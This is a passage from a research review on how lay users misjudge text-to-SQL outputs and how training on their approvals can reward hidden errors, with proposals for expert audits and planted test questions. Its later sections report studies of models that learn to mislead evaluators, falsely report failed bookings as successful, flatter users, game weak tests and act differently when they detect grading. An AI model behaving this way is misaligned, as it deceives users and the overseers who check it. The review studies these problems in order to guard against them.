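A false approval can also have a stronger effect in a store than in a training set. In training, a wrong pair is one among hundreds or thousands and has no effect until the next round of training. Once stored, it can appear as a correct example in the prompt for the next similar question.

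Take the parser from the first section, whose users approved 720 correct queries and 100 wrong ones. If an assistant stored all 820 and picked three at random for each new question, the chance of including at least one wrong query would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{720}{820}\right)^3 \approx 32\%$$

although only 12% of the stored queries are wrong. Real systems pick similar questions, not random ones, so the errors would be less evenly spread. Most questions might get three correct examples, while a question about students "higher than" some average might get three that all use `>=`.

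## How often non-experts judge wrongly

The harm that false approvals do, in a store or in a training set, depends on how often users give them. The students who tested Iyer and colleagues' academic search engine approved 6.3% of wrong queries and rejected 6.1% of correct ones. In other studies, the false approval rate ranges from about 2% to 50%. The people, queries and displays differed too much for an average to mean much, but these differences help explain when users can tell correct queries from wrong ones.

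### Crowd workers checking a restated question

In *Learning to Learn Semantic Parsers from Natural Language Supervision* (Labutov, Yang and Mitchell, 2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked how a parser had interpreted questions about emails and people's careers. A program translated each of the parser's queries back into English, and the worker compared the translation with the question. One question was how many places Brad had worked before September 10th. The translation was "find employment [Brad] had, prior to [September 10th]", a request for a list of jobs instead of a number. The worker replied that the system should also count them.

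Of the 4,321 responses, about 4% corrected a query that was already correct, and about 1% approved a wrong one. These are shares of all responses, but they can be used to bound the false rejection rate among correct queries and the false approval rate among wrong ones. The responses covered 2,271 questions, each with one to three of the parser's candidate queries. If the candidates for each question were all different, at most one could match the gold query, so at most 53% of the queries were correct and at least 47% were wrong. The false approval rate was therefore at most about $1/0.47 \approx 2\%$, and the false rejection rate was at least about $4/0.53 \approx 8\%$.

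The task made errors unusually easy to catch. Workers compared two English sentences and didn't need to know the answer to the question. Their instructions also told them to respond as if correcting someone who had misunderstood, so they were looking for mistakes. Even so, they missed more errors when the gold query was longer, though its length had little effect on how often they rejected correct queries.

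### Engineers reading SQL and query plans

People who read the query itself did far worse. Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, recruited four volunteer software engineers with more than five years' experience but no special expertise in SQL. The engineers judged whether each of about 20 queries, half of them wrong, matched its question. The questions came from the two hardest levels of the Spider collection.

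Each engineer saw half the queries in SQL and the other half as a plan of short numbered steps. For a question about the official language of the country whose head of state is Beatrix, the steps are to find the country, list the languages of every country, keep the official ones, and match the two results by country code.

With SQL, the engineers correctly judged 50% of the wrong queries and only 25% of the correct ones, or 34% overall, which is worse than guessing at random. With plans, they correctly judged 53% of the wrong queries and 79% of the correct ones, or 67% overall.

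Nearly all the improvement that Eyal and colleagues found with plans came from a drop in false rejections, from 75% to 21%. Detection of wrong queries rose by only three points, and the engineers approved 47% of the wrong queries even with plans, so the figures hardly support the paper's conclusion that plans help people detect wrong queries.

The experiment was also very small. If each engineer judged every query once, each rate is based on about 20 judgments. The published numbers are slightly inconsistent too. If half the queries were wrong, scores of 50% and 25% should average 37.5%, not 34%, and the paper gives the number of queries as 22 in one place and 20 in another. The engineers clearly struggled, but the exact rates are uncertain.

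### Wrong results that people accept after checking

Other researchers let people correct queries as well as judge them. In *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), 30 university students, half of whom had never used SQL, worked on Spider questions with three tools. They had ten minutes for eight questions with each tool, and could skip any that were too hard.

MISP, the tool that Yao and colleagues built for part confirmation, gives users multiple-choice questions about uncertain parts of the query. DIY and SQLucid both provide step-by-step explanations of the query. DIY users can choose replacement names and values from menus, while SQLucid users can rewrite any step in their own words, see its result, and highlight the data it refers to.

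| Tool | Questions finished, out of 8 | Finished questions with a wrong result | Average confidence, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.0 | 44% | 3.79 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 33% | 5.29 |
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 15% | 6.42 |

The third column gives the share of accepted results that were wrong. This depends on the parser as well as the user, so it is not a false approval rate. The parser's first query was correct about half the time with each tool. MISP users accepted fewer wrong results per person (about 1.4) than DIY users (about 1.9) because they finished so few questions. SQLucid users accepted about 1.0.

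Knowledge of SQL made little difference with SQLucid. Students who had never used SQL answered 5.4 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.9 for those who wrote it fluently.

Confidence rose with accuracy across the three tools, but it can also rise with little gain in accuracy. In a second test with eight people, Tian and colleagues started with a plain version of SQLucid's explanations, then added the highlighting and the step-by-step results. These features significantly increased confidence, but the share of finished questions with a correct result rose only from 81.6% to 84.3%.

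*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 people on queries that were all wrong. Participants repaired 56% of them. The rate ranged from 53% to 60% depending on whether they edited the SQL directly or used step-by-step explanations, a diagram or a chatbot, but these differences were not significant. Query difficulty mattered much more, with participants repairing 73% of easy queries, 63% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones.

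A failed repair doesn't mean the person missed the error, since they may have noticed it but been unable to fix it. Ning and colleagues also excluded queries that participants left unchanged, less than 10% of the data. These would include the clearest false approvals, because anyone who mistook a wrong query for a correct one would have left it unchanged.

### People who can read SQL

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* studied 20 people who knew SQL, mostly working analysts and graduate students. Ten used a GPT-4o-based assistant that showed its SQL and let them edit it, and the other ten wrote SQL by hand. Each answered 12 questions from the BIRD collection, with hints about which columns to use.

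People who used the assistant were faster, but they got only 46% of their answers right, compared with 64% for people who worked by hand. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the assistant timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. The first version of the paper, from November 2025, favoured the assistant. The researchers later found that they could not trace its accuracy figures to graded answers, so they graded every answer again.

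Most of the mistakes were hard to see. Of the 65 wrong answers from the assistant's users, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. Adding the 55 correct answers gives 89 plausible results, of which 38% were wrong. For people writing SQL by hand, 25% of plausible results were wrong (26 of 103).

These percentages don't show how many of the assistant's errors users caught. The researchers had no record of the SQL the assistant first proposed, so they couldn't tell whether a user had missed, fixed or introduced an error. They acknowledge that they can't say whether people catch queries that are wrong without any obvious sign.

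Recordings of some participants thinking aloud suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy. When the assistant's users said something positive during a task, 57% of their answers were right, compared with 38% when they didn't. For people working by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Neither difference was significant. Confusion was a better guide, as the assistant's users got 31% of answers right when they sounded confused and 67% when they didn't, but only four of these users had usable recordings.

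### Why the error rates differ so much

| Study | People | What they checked | Cases | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labutov and colleagues | Crowd workers | English restatements of queries | 4,321 responses | At most about 2% false approvals, at least 8% false rejections |
| Eyal and colleagues | Four engineers | Hard queries in SQL | About 40 judgments | 50% false approvals, 75% false rejections |
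| Eyal and colleagues | The same engineers | Hard queries as plans | About 40 judgments | 47% false approvals, 21% false rejections |
| Tian and colleagues | 30 students | Queries they could correct | About 450 finished questions | 15% to 44% of accepted results wrong |
| Ning and colleagues | 26 people with mixed SQL skills | Wrong queries to repair | About 570 tasks | 44% of repairs unsuccessful |
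| *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* | Ten SQL users with an assistant | SQL and its results | 120 answers | 38% of plausible results wrong |

The false approval rates in the first two rows differ at least twenty-five-fold, probably in large part because the engineers saw only hard queries, while the crowd workers' questions varied in difficulty. The crowd workers also read English instead of code and had to write down what was wrong, which takes more thought than clicking a button.

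None of these experiments closely matches the conditions in which people use a deployed parser. In most of them, about half the queries or more were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. People who use a parser that is right nine times out of ten may check its answers less carefully. Participants also worked on questions that weren't their own, as did the users in the OpenStreetMap experiment.

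### What makes a wrong answer look right

A wrong answer is often of the right type, so it can look correct. Tian and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks which airport had the most flights to the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022. The parser searches only January and ignores the year. The database still returns the name of an airport, so the researcher finds the mistake only by reading the explanation of each step.

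Many errors are of this kind. Eyal and colleagues classified 167 errors made by their parser. About 21% involved the wrong calculation, such as a sum instead of an average, 10% left out a filter, and 7% used the wrong test, such as `>` instead of `<`. Only six errors produced a malformed query that a program could reject without running it.

Users can miss a mistake in a number that they would notice in a list. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, one question was how many authors were named Adam. Four of the assistant's ten users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The number 39 looks as reasonable as 21, but if the users had seen the 39 names, they would have had a good chance of noticing Douglas Adams.

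But long lists are also hard to check. Tian and colleagues point out that without an explanation, a non-expert can only look through the result and judge whether it seems reasonable, which takes too long when there are many rows and columns. A missing name is also harder to notice than one that doesn't belong.

Errors involving several tables seem harder to handle than errors in a single value, although the evidence is inconsistent. Ning and colleagues report that participants did best with errors in single values and conditions, repairing about 60% of them, but the success rate for both types is 33% in another table in their paper.

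### What makes a correct answer look wrong

A correct query can return an answer that looks wrong because the database is incomplete. Missing data caused most of the false rejections in Iyer and colleagues' search engine. DIY had a similar problem because it showed each step's result on a small sample of the data. The sample sometimes left out relevant rows, so its results didn't match those from the full database, which confused users. To avoid this, SQLucid runs every step on the full database.

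Empty results also make people suspicious. One of Ning and colleagues' participants said that an empty result had revealed a problem with the query. An empty result is often a good clue, but sometimes nothing in the database matches. If the tutor asks which history students have a GPA above 3.9, the correct result is empty because the highest GPA among them is 3.6, but she may reasonably think the search failed. In Spider's development set, 49 of the 1,034 gold queries return nothing, so anyone who always treats an empty result as an error would reject all 49. Questions with empty answers can also lead to false approvals, because many wrong queries return nothing too.

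A surprising figure can have the same effect, as when the tutor trusts last term's honours list over the database. A tie can too, if the query limits how many rows it returns. Eyal and colleagues note that 187 of Spider's development queries do this. If two students share the highest grade and the query returns only one row, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a tutor who remembers the other student may think the answer is wrong.

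People may also reject a query because they can't follow it. This would explain why the engineers rejected 75% of correct queries when shown in SQL but only 21% when shown as plans, although Eyal and colleagues do not report asking them why. An easier format could therefore lead people to approve more queries, correct or not, without making them much better at finding errors.

### Shoppers' star ratings on eBay

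The people in these experiments knew they were taking part in a study. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) looked at ratings from ordinary eBay shoppers, the same product-title ratings that had proved too unreliable for training a translation system. A shopper who hovered over a Spanish title could see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and 58% of the titles averaged five stars.

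Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same translations. Their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ratings ($\rho = -0.05$), but the experts barely agreed with each other either ($\kappa = 0.12$, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Product titles are often strings of keywords, and it is hard to say whether a translation of one deserves three stars or four.

Another three annotators had the easier task of saying whether they agreed with a shopper's rating. They were more consistent with each other ($\kappa = 0.45$), and their majority vote agreed with 42.3% of 2,000 ratings. They tended to agree with high ratings and disagree with low ones, so the shoppers' typical mistake was closer to a false rejection than a false approval. For example, shoppers gave one star to a translated title for a packet of bean seeds that experts rated 4.66. The 2,000 ratings were a balanced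 sample, but most ratings in the full log were high, so agreement across the full log was probably higher than 42.3%.

Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been reacting to the photograph, the product or their experience of buying it. Some may have given false ratings on purpose. A database user could similarly click "wrong" because an answer was slow or unwelcome.

Training showed what the ratings were worth. The table gives BLEU scores on a separate set of product titles.

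| What the translation system learned from | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No shopping data | 28.38 |
| Logged translations, with star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same, with the ratings randomised | 28.19 |
| All logged translations, ignoring the ratings | 34.47 |
| Only translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

Using the ratings as rewards worked no better than using random numbers. Ordinary training on the five-star translations added about six points, but so did training on a random selection, and the differences among the last three rows were not significant. The gain came from training on the output of eBay's existing translator for product titles, not from shoppers' ratings. Similarly, a parser that improves after training on approved queries might have improved as much without the approvals. To find out whether the approvals helped, researchers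 would have to train another copy on randomly chosen queries from the same log.

Shoppers' clicks were more useful than their explicit feedback. When someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura", so the reward favoured "candado" instead. Training on 164,065 such examples raised the overlap between titles and searches to 68.1%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training on logged translations. The BLEU score barely changed, rising from 34.39 to 34.52. Like Alexa users' rephrased requests, the clicks required no extra effort from users.

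### Planted errors and unreliable answer keys

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* recommends measuring error detection directly, by planting queries that run but return wrong results and counting how many each group of users catches. This would give a false approval rate for known errors, and unaltered queries could provide the false rejection rate.

But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested this with an automatic checker instead of people, using correct answers planted with eight kinds of error, 60 examples of each. The checker withheld every answer whose planted error was covered by its fixed rules, and 70% to 90% of those whose errors required more judgment. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the text-to-SQL system had produced itself.

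The checker also withheld between a third and two fifths of the correct answers before anyone planted errors in them. It was therefore only slightly more likely to withhold a real mistake than a correct answer, although the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways. If people also find planted errors easier to spot, an experiment that uses only planted errors will overstate how reliable people are.

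Any such measurement also depends on knowing which queries are wrong, and most of the studies above relied on benchmark gold queries for this. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), SQL experts reviewed answers from two models that an automatic test had marked wrong, and agreed that they were wrong only 36.8% and 36.3% of the time. The paper estimates that 17.5% of its 508 questions have a faulty gold query. For example, one question is which car model saves the most gasoline. The database stores miles per gallon as text, so the gold query sorts the figures alphabetically and returns "citroen". The tested model's query converts them to numbers and returns "mazda". A user who approved "mazda" would be right, but the benchmark would count the approval as false.

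## Whether a parser learns to please users who cannot check it

An operator who has no gold queries can still count approvals, and may use the count to choose between two parsers or to train a new one. Let $c$ be a parser's accuracy, $a$ the false approval rate and $b$ the false rejection rate. Users approve a share $1-b$ of the correct queries and a share $a$ of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is

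$$(1-b)\,c + a\,(1-c) \;=\; a + (1-a-b)\,c$$

A parser can score higher by being right more often, but it can also do so by making mistakes that users are less likely to notice, because that raises $a$.

### Mistakes that only weaken the signal

If the false approval rate $a$ and the false rejection rate $b$ are the same for every parser, a higher approval rate means higher accuracy as long as $a + b$ is below 1. With $a$ at 50% and $b$ at 10%, improving a parser's accuracy from 80% to 95% raises its approval rate from 82% to 88%. The rise in approval is only 0.4 times the rise in accuracy, so the operator needs roughly six times as many judgments to detect the improvement.

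*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that a model still improves during training if $1-a-b$ is positive, but more slowly. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a program gave a model deliberately unreliable verdicts during training. The best score on unit tests (small checks of a program's output) was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, and still 0.851 when both were 40%. At 50% each, the verdicts were coin flips and the best score was 0.781, so informative verdicts added only about 0.11. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

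Training tolerates careless errors because they are random. If one user carelessly approves a wrong query, the next user will probably reject it. In a review of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger sometimes ruined it. In an arithmetic experiment covered by the review, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a reliable grader. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

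### How the less accurate parser can win

Lay users' mistakes are not random, since some wrong answers look more plausible than others. Here are two imaginary parsers whose users never reject a correct query:

| | Correct | Wrong, but approved | Wrong and rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser A | 70% | 3% | 27% | 73% |
| Parser B | 60% | 24% | 16% | 84% |

Users approve 10% of parser A's errors and 60% of parser B's. As a result, parser B has an approval rate 11 points higher than parser A's, although it is wrong more often. Its approval rate would be higher whenever users approved more than 32.5% of its errors. If users never reject correct queries, the approval rate is 100% minus the share of visible errors, which are wrong queries that users reject. Hidden errors, the wrong queries that users approve, count as successes.

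When users reject correct results, a less accurate parser can also end up with more approvals. Suppose one parser matches names exactly and is always right, but a fifth of its results are empty, and users reject half of those because they look like failures. Its approval rate is 90%. Another parser matches names loosely, so it always returns something, but it is wrong for 30% of questions. If users notice only a fifth of those errors, its approval rate is 94%. Training on approvals would favour loose matching.

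Both examples are invented. Non-experts' measured error rates differ enough to make such a reversal possible, but they don't come from the same users judging two parsers.

### Visible errors get repaired, hidden ones stay

Iyer and colleagues' loop is open to a slower version of the same problem. A programmer corrects the queries that users flag, and the parser trains on the ones they approve. Suppose parser B enters this loop, users ask 100 kinds of question, and an error hidden from one user is hidden from all of them. The parser gets 60 kinds right, makes visible errors on 16, and makes hidden errors on 24. The programmer repairs the 16. If the parser then learns every pair perfectly, its accuracy becomes

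$$1 - a(1-c) = 1 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 76\%$$

and stays there. Users now approve everything, so the programmer never sees the other 24 kinds. The operator sees approval climb from 84% to 100% while the annotation bill falls to nothing, which is also what success would look like. Parser A would stop at 97%.

The outcome depends heavily on whether errors stay hidden. If each user independently had a 60% chance of missing an error, and one correct annotation outweighed any number of mistaken approvals, only about three of the 100 kinds would still be wrong after five users had asked about each. Real users are somewhere between missing errors independently and all missing the same ones, because five people could easily overlook the same missing year.

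The model could be too pessimistic, because training on a repaired query can also improve the parser's answers to other questions. If one user notices the missing year in a list of ACL papers, the correction may fix the same error for every conference. The model could also be too optimistic, because training on hidden errors can spread them to questions the parser used to get right.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a semantic parser learns to please users who cannot check it. A test would require retraining a parser on lay users' approvals for many rounds while experts separately tracked its accuracy. Iyer and colleagues came closest, but the "Accuracy" they report for each stage is the users' approval rate. Very few approvals in the final stage were mistaken, so the parser probably did improve, but these users were searching a literature they knew, which is about as favourable a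 case as one could choose.

*Natural language to SQL in low-code platforms* (2023) describes a commercial system whose designers recognised that users may leave wrong SQL unchanged. They retrain only on queries that users edited, after a filter removes pairs that look wrong. This keeps unnoticed errors out of the training data, but it discards the correct queries that users left alone and requires users who can edit SQL.

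Text-to-SQL researchers have found hidden errors even when a program checks the results. Many now train parsers by reinforcement learning, rewarding the parser when its query returns the correct result. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) points out that the results are compared on only one database, so spurious queries also earn the reward. The paper reports an exploit in one public training tool, since fixed, and the same gap in another tool and in eight published systems. It proposes a reward that requires a match on several databases, including some that the parser never sees, which would expose the query that counts physics students instead of students with a high GPA. But this reward needs a gold query to run on each database, and an operator has none for users' new questions.

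Even a reliable check of the answer misses some faults in the query. In an example from *Reward Blindness* (2026), a parser writes a query that counts female students correctly but joins a table of courses it doesn't need. The query earns the full reward, although it is slower and could break when someone changes the database's layout.

### Having an expert check some approvals

The obvious remedy is for an expert to check a random sample of approved queries. In the two-parser example, 3 of parser A's 73 approvals are wrong (4%), and 24 of parser B's 84 are wrong (29%). An expert who checked 100 approvals from each parser would find about 4 errors in parser A's sample and 29 in parser B's. Spider's annotators took roughly six minutes a question, and at that pace each sample would take about ten hours to check.

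The sample has to come from the approved queries, since the loop already sends the rejected ones to a programmer. It also has to be random, because an expert who looks only at complaints or odd-looking results will miss the errors that produce plausible results.

An audit can improve the parser as well as measure it. In the loop that stalled at 76%, if the expert checked a random tenth of the approved queries in every round and corrected the wrong ones, the 24 hidden errors would fall to about eight after ten rounds, bringing accuracy to roughly 92%.

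Experts will miss some errors, such as the query that confuses two students called Alice. They also have to guess what the user meant, and when a question has two reasonable readings, the user's click may be better evidence than the expert's opinion. A sample can also miss rare errors. If one approval in 200 has a particular fault, a sample of 100 has only about a 39% chance of including it.

*Never the Number* (2026), a report on a deployed text-to-SQL system, suggests a more drastic response. The developers kept rules and templates as the main way of answering questions and considered their fine-tuned model acceptable only as a fallback, because users couldn't tell a plausible wrong number from a correct one.

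### Limiting how far training can move the parser

Developers of language models usually restrain training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this does to behaviour that people wrongly reward. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear.) Training looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

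$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker restraint. The best solution multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one:

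$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Suppose a parser answers the tutor's question with the correct query 50% of the time, the plausible `>=` query 30% of the time and an obviously wrong query 20% of the time. Users approve the first two and reject the third, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0.

| $\beta$ | Correct | Hidden error | Visible error | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
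| 0 (no training) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 34% | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 37% | 1% | 99% |
| No restraint | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 100% |

The hidden error becomes more common even though users don't prefer it to the correct query. Shapira and colleagues prove that, when training is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the other outputs' average. The `>=` query easily meets this condition because the other outputs include obvious failures as well as the correct query, and the failures' low rewards bring down the average.

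The restraint does not help in this example, because it slows the improvement in accuracy as much as the growth of the hidden error. The restraint matters more if users slightly prefer the wrong answer. Suppose they approve the `>=` query every time but the correct one only 90% of the time, because some of them remember last term's honours list. Accuracy then rises to about 56% at $\beta = 2$, falls back to 50% at about $\beta = 5$, and goes to zero without a restraint. A moderate restraint would keep most of the gain and prevent the collapse, but the operator can't find the right setting from approvals, because they keep rising even as accuracy falls.

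Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for the unwanted behaviour, just large enough to stop that behaviour from increasing. A parser's operator could do this for a specific error found in an audit, such as leaving out a year, but not for errors that nobody had yet identified.

### Convincing people who could run the code

The best evidence that training can raise the false approval rate is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks, then had people judge answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a model wrote Python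 programs. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs.

Live human judgments would have been too expensive for training, so Wen and colleagues used substitutes. For the passages, they used models trained on earlier human judgments. For the programs, they gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

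| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Without this restriction, fixing obvious errors would raise the rate by leaving the subtle ones, even if no error had become more convincing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the original reward caused the problem.

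The programming task is the closer match for a semantic parser. After training, wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas those from before training usually failed the first. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Students spent slightly longer on them and still made more mistakes in judging them. If users tend to check one or two familiar rows of a table, a parser could similarly learn to get those rows right even when the rest are wrong.

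A parser that outputs only queries gives users no argument for its answer, so the passage results apply mainly to assistants that add an explanation. The parser's users are less able to check its output than the students were, since the students could make up an input and work out the right output by hand. But the operator has a record of every query and can have an expert read any of them without a time limit.

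Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model may also be misled. An auditor should therefore run the query on small test tables with known answers, rather than judge it by reading it.

The "can't tell" option that Iyer and colleagues gave their users helps only when users realise that they are guessing. In their experiments, Wen and colleagues asked people how confident they were. After training, more people were 100% confident in wrong answers about the passages. With the programs, people made most of the extra mistakes at 75% confidence, so a "can't tell" button might have caught some of them. We don't know how many, because the experiment's payments discouraged people from choosing 50%.

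### Thumbs-up as a reward

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from users simulated by language models, over several rounds. In one test, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, with a tool that always returned an error. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when told about it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded.

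A database assistant is in much the same position when its query fails and the user sees only the reply. But a false report of the result would be easy to prevent, because the system can show the database's result directly or have a program compare the number in the reply with the number the database returned. However, this comparison cannot show whether the query ignored a condition in the question.

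Williams and colleagues also tried using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. A database assistant could similarly learn to steer people towards questions it can answer. An audit of its queries would not catch this, because the steering happens before the assistant writes a query.

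In another test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to those users while behaving well with everyone else. A parser that receives only the question has little information for treating users differently. An assistant that remembers past conversations has more, so an audit should include approvals from users who approve nearly everything.

The main real-world case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting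 sycophancy. Because OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, this case is weaker evidence than an experiment.

A bare SQL query can't flatter a user, but a team deploying a parser could face a release decision like OpenAI's. OpenAI's new model did well on automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. An expert audit of a parser is likewise of little use if a good approval rate can overrule it.

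People can also prefer a less reliable assistant even if it was never trained on their approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with the resulting versions. The version told to put accuracy first averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, while the ordinary version, which had no special instructions, averaged 4.41. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, and the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version.

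This is the same kind of reversal as in the two-parser example. But accuracy and satisfaction were measured on different tasks, and people may have disliked the tone rather than the disagreement. Versions told to flatter scored no better than the ordinary model. A parser rarely has to contradict anyone, although an assistant that told the tutor her honours list was out of date might lose a thumbs-up.

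Training on ratings can also distort the wording around an answer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that earned the top rating for more than 80% of its responses after RLHF, but those responses also contained more unverified claims and other misleading language.

### A case where hidden errors did not spread

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found much less harm in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained two copies of a small programming model on the same 250 tasks. One was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other also had to pass about 105 more tests per task.

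The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but in these conditions training on them did not noticeably harm the model's accuracy. On new tasks, the copy trained with strong tests was only 0.20 points more accurate than the copy trained with weak tests, and the true difference was probably below 0.75. Wrong programs that passed the weak tests did not become more common during training. Nearly half of them had real bugs, but the model had been writing the same kinds of wrong program from the start.

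Wen and colleagues also used weak tests and got a much worse result, possibly because their problems were harder. When a model rarely finds a correct solution, the easiest way to earn a reward may be to pass a weak test with a wrong one. If so, the danger for a parser is greatest on complex questions, which users also find hardest to check. But the experiments differ in other ways, and Zhang's covers only small models and 400 training steps.

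Zhang also found a simple way to predict, before training, which tasks would later give the model undeserved rewards. He sampled programs from the original model and noted which tasks had wrong programs that passed the weak tests. This closely predicted where the undeserved rewards would occur (a rank correlation of 0.80). An operator with some gold queries could do something similar by looking for wrong queries whose results a user would probably accept. The operator could then send those kinds of question to an expert, regardless of how users judge the answers.

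### Planted questions, and models that recognise a test

An operator can also give the parser questions with known answers and keep them out of its training data. If users' approval rises while accuracy on these questions stays flat or falls, the parser is probably getting better at pleasing users rather than at answering their questions correctly. The comparison needs a fair number of questions, because with 200, parser A's ten-point lead over parser B would barely exceed what chance could produce, assuming their mistakes were unrelated.

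Planted questions cover only the kinds of question the operator thought to include. The operator should also run each query on more than one database, to catch wrong queries that happen to return the right answer on one of them.

A further difficulty is that large language models may detect that they are being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models do what they believe the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained copies of each on invented documents. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, and others described one that rewards honesty. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as preferring the opposite.

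The test was a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

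These results don't apply to a small parser that turns questions into SQL, because such a parser does not represent a grader. They could apply to an assistant built on a large model, especially one trained further on clicks, although the experiments used automatic graders and coding tasks rather than database users. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that detected a test and changed their answers to suit it. Planted questions should therefore look like ordinary traffic. The simplest way to get them is to take a random sample of real users' questions from the log and have an expert write gold queries for them.
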